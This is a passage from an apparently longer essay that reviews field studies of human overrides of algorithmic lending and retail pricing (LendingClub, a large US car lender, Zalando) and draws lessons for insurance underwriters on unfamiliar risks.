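LendingClub, an American lending platform, sets interest rates by algorithm and has its staff verify some borrowers. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020. The verified borrowers paid higher rates, and the rate adjustments helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's own prediction.

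A higher interest rate can itself cause a default by making the payments harder to meet. To separate this effect from the borrowers' existing risk, the researchers used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016. They concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified borrowers who were riskier to begin with. Insurers have less of this problem because a surcharge doesn't make a fire more likely, though it does affect who buys.

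LendingClub chose whom to verify at random for only some loans, which weakens the comparison. According to the company's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, it has verified 69.6% of the loans issued since 2008. It primarily targets suspected fraud, doubtful credit profiles and applications with conflicting details, such as a high income for the stated job, and it lists random selection last among its reasons. Two borrowers with the same credit profile may therefore differ in whatever made LendingClub suspicious, and part of the result may reflect how well the company chose whom to check.

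Woo and colleagues attribute the improvement to people processing the same information differently. But verification can also produce new information, such as payslips and tax forms. An insurer would want to know which mattered, because it could build a better reading of existing data into its model but would need to keep paying someone to ask for documents.

### Catching a model that contradicts itself

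Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the people had and whether they could see an explanation of the algorithm's evaluations. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone.

Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when its reasons were contradictory, and those disagreements were better chosen. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that a contradiction meant the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another. Seeing the reasons didn't make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose when to disagree. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

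In insurance, a model might give a haulage firm a low price while listing its heavy lorries and long routes as the main reasons. That mismatch would be a good reason to review the price. There would be no such warning for the courier with self-driving vans, because nothing on its form looks inconsistent.

### Car loans priced by a person or a machine

The strongest evidence against human underwriters comes from one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. From 2013 it ran an automated underwriting system alongside its staff. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or a person. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

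The machine's loans earned a profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%, and their annual interest rate was 0.44 percentage points higher.

The underwriters did worst with risky borrowers. Jansen and colleagues divided borrowers into quarters by credit score and by debt payments as a share of income:

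| Borrowers | Machine's profit advantage, by credit score | Machine's profit advantage, by debt burden |
|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Second | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Third | 2.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Riskiest quarter | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* attributes the gap partly to people's limited capacity to analyse complex problems and partly to conflicts between the underwriters' interests and the lender's. The evidence for a conflict comes from the lender's rule that underwriters needed an exception, and had to charge a higher rate, to lend a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that threshold, they could offer a competitive rate without an exception.

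Dealers take bids from several lenders, so an underwriter who wanted to win business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under the threshold. The borrowers that human underwriters approved in this range had lower credit scores and more debt than would otherwise be expected, and received especially low rates. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in this range was 8 percentage points, or 38%, lower than on the human underwriters' loans. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points, nearly three times its overall advantage.

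An insurer could check its own files for the same behaviour. If its underwriters need approval for a credit above 15%, it could compare the later claims of customers who received 14% or 15% with those of customers who received 10%.

The lender assigned applications to the two sides at random, but the resulting loans weren't randomly assigned, because each side approved different borrowers and won different auctions. The study therefore compares two ways of running a lending business rather than two ways of pricing the same 140,000 borrowers. This makes it more relevant to insurance, where competing quotes create the same winner's curse.

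### Overrides in retail

The online fashion retailer Zalando forecasts demand for each product at 15 possible discounts, and an algorithm picks the discount expected to earn the most. Category managers, each responsible for a range such as men's boots, can then lower the price further. They usually have more information about fashion trends than the algorithm uses, but they have to choose the same discount for every country.

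*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* describes two trials that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran at Zalando. Managers proposed price overrides as usual, but the retailer blocked them for a random group of products. The first trial covered only the half of the overrides that Zalando's forecasts ranked lowest, and the second covered all of them.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
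| Overrides blocked | Lowest-ranked half | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The figures for the second trial cover only products that managers had overridden. The 237% makes the change look larger than it was, because some products in the first trial would otherwise have made a loss, which made the starting figure small.

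The average result of the second trial combined two opposite effects. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides lowered profit, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it, though that increase could be chance. Zalando could therefore tell in advance which overrides were worth keeping by comparing the profit margin its system predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the system's own price.

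An insurer couldn't safely copy this filter for unfamiliar risks, because the filter would rely on predictions from the model whose accuracy is in doubt. For the firm with revenue of $2 billion, the regression tree predicted claims of $100,000 when the right figure was $302,000. An underwriter who tripled the price would be correct, but the filter would block the override because it would be a gross overcharge relative to the tree's prediction.

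Some of Zalando's good overrides may have helped by exceeding a limit on price changes rather than by correcting a wrong forecast. The retailer limits how far its algorithm can change a price in a week, partly to stop it from acting on forecasts far outside its data, but managers can exceed those limits. Huelden and colleagues believe the most profitable overrides were cases where the forecast supported a bigger change and a manager who knew the product was willing to make it.

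The trials also tested only price cuts. Correcting the price of an unfamiliar risk will often require a surcharge, which a Zalando manager cannot apply.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report that merchants at a retailer of car replacement parts reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides lowered profit for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A growing product has a short sales history, and its past sales are a poor guide to future ones, so merchants who knew the market could improve on the tool's decisions.

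People can also catch pricing errors that are large enough to spot without expertise. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions two algorithms running without human supervision, one that priced a textbook at $23 million and another that priced thousands of products at a penny. The GLM's threefold overestimate for the $2 billion firm would be much harder to spot.

### Replacing a model and adjusting it

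The car lender compared a machine with a person, while Credit2B's trial compared suppliers who all had the model's score, half of whom had more freedom to adjust it. Both results can be right, because someone less accurate than a model can still improve its predictions.

Suppose a rating model's typical error on a group of submissions is $200 and an underwriter's is $300. If the underwriter sets the price alone, the typical error rises to $300. If the errors are independent and the insurer takes a weighted average, with 69% of the weight on the model, it falls to about $166. In general, the best weight for the underwriter is

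w = (σₘ² − ρσₘσᵤ) / (σₘ² + σᵤ² − 2ρσₘσᵤ),

where σₘ and σᵤ are the typical errors of the model and the underwriter, and ρ is the correlation between them. The weight is positive only if ρ is less than σₘ/σᵤ, which is two thirds here. An underwriter who makes nearly the same mistakes as the model, only larger ones, has nothing to add.

A slider suits this kind of partial adjustment, because it starts at the model's figure.

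Whether people replaced a model's recommendation or adjusted it can't explain all the results. The Chinese officers and the merchants also started from a model's recommendation, and they often made it worse.

### Complex cases and unfamiliar ones

Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's advantage grew with the complexity of the loan. They define complexity as the expected size of the error in predicting default, which is not the same as a lack of data. Their finding is therefore not enough reason for an insurer to automate hard submissions that are also unfamiliar.

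If a borrower has a 50% chance of defaulting, the best possible forecast is 0.5, and it will miss by 0.5 whether or not the borrower pays, even if the lender has data on a million similar loans. This loan is complex but familiar. Another borrower might have a 5% chance of defaulting but belong to a group the lender has never served, and the model might put the chance at 20%. That loan need not look complex, but the model is wrong about it, and only data on the new group or knowledge from elsewhere could correct the error.

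Software is better than people at weighing many recorded facts at once, which puts people at a disadvantage in complex cases. The Chinese officers had the same difficulty with borrowers who had several other loans. In an unfamiliar case, the software has few relevant facts to weigh, so it loses much of that advantage. The car-loan result is therefore weak evidence against overriding the model on an unfamiliar risk. People are not necessarily accurate on such risks, though, and in the laboratory they also got worse on some kinds of unfamiliar case.

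The private firms without social media accounts and the car parts with growing sales are better comparisons, and overrides helped with both. But Credit2B's model had presumably learned from many other private firms, and the retailer had sold car parts before, so these cases are most like the new haulage firm with ordinary lorries. None of the field studies includes a case like the first courier with self-driving vans.

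Human overrides don't always help, even when there is little data on an individual. Jansen and colleagues thought human discretion might help with borrowers who had short credit histories, but the machine's advantage was largest among the borrowers who were hardest to assess. An underwriter who buys loans from thousands of dealerships probably never meets the borrower, and so lacks the firsthand knowledge that a supplier may have from visiting a customer's warehouse.

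### Private information and opinion

The suppliers and the Chinese officers did best when they knew facts that the model lacked. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

A company's records don't always make clear whether an adjustment rests on a fact or an opinion. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined a commercial bank where a scorecard gives each business borrower a preliminary rating and a manager then sets the final one. A random forest predicted more than 95% of the final ratings from data the bank already held, including the financial figures the scorecard had used and assessments of the borrower's management.

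This suggests that the managers rarely relied on anything the bank hadn't recorded. The test measured how well software could imitate the managers, not how well their ratings predicted defaults, so it doesn't show that their changes were wrong. A high score is also easier to reach if managers usually keep the preliminary rating. Still, the bank doesn't need a manager to make a predictable adjustment. It can add the adjustment to the scorecard if it improves the ratings, or drop it if it doesn't.

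An insurer could run the same test on its overrides. If a model can predict from the application form that an underwriter will add 20% to any courier's price, the insurer should compare couriers' past claims with their technical prices, and change the rating plan if the claims justify the surcharge. The overrides that the model can't predict reflect both private information and noise. To separate the two, the insurer could use the written reasons in its exception log to compare later claims on policies where the underwriter cited a new fact with claims on policies where the underwriter didn't.

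Experience with similar cases also makes a fact easier to price. A supplier who hears that a customer is about to lose its largest contract has probably seen other firms in that position, but an underwriter pricing driverless vans has no earlier ones to compare them with.

### Rare, late and catastrophic claims

Insurers would need larger trials than the lenders did to get equally clear results. The 6.8% reduction in car-loan defaults implies that about 23.5% of the underwriters' loans defaulted. A researcher would need about 11,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If only 2% of policies produced a claim, detecting the same relative reduction would require about 160,000 policies in each group. Insurers would have to pool their records to find that many unfamiliar policies.

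A mistake can also cost an insurer far more, relative to its profit, than it costs a lender. If the Chinese lender lost an entire average loan, the loss would cancel the profit on about 12 others. The cyber policy priced earlier costs $4,964 and covers up to $1 million. If profit is 5% of the premium, one claim for the full amount cancels the profit on about 4,000 policies. Generous discounts could therefore look successful for years, as the larger loans did in China.

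Retailers also don't face this kind of adverse selection, since a coat costs Zalando the same whoever buys it. An insurer repeating Zalando's trial would have to track customers' claims as well as sales.

The delay before claims arrive affects the underwriters' incentives too. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on the default rate of the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months, as well as on the number of loans. Afterwards, information from the interviews added more to profit, and home-town ties did less damage. But the officers also did more harm where the AI had the advantage, such as with borrowers who had several loans. A liability insurer would struggle to make the same change, because after 12 months the number of policies sold may be the only result a manager can measure.
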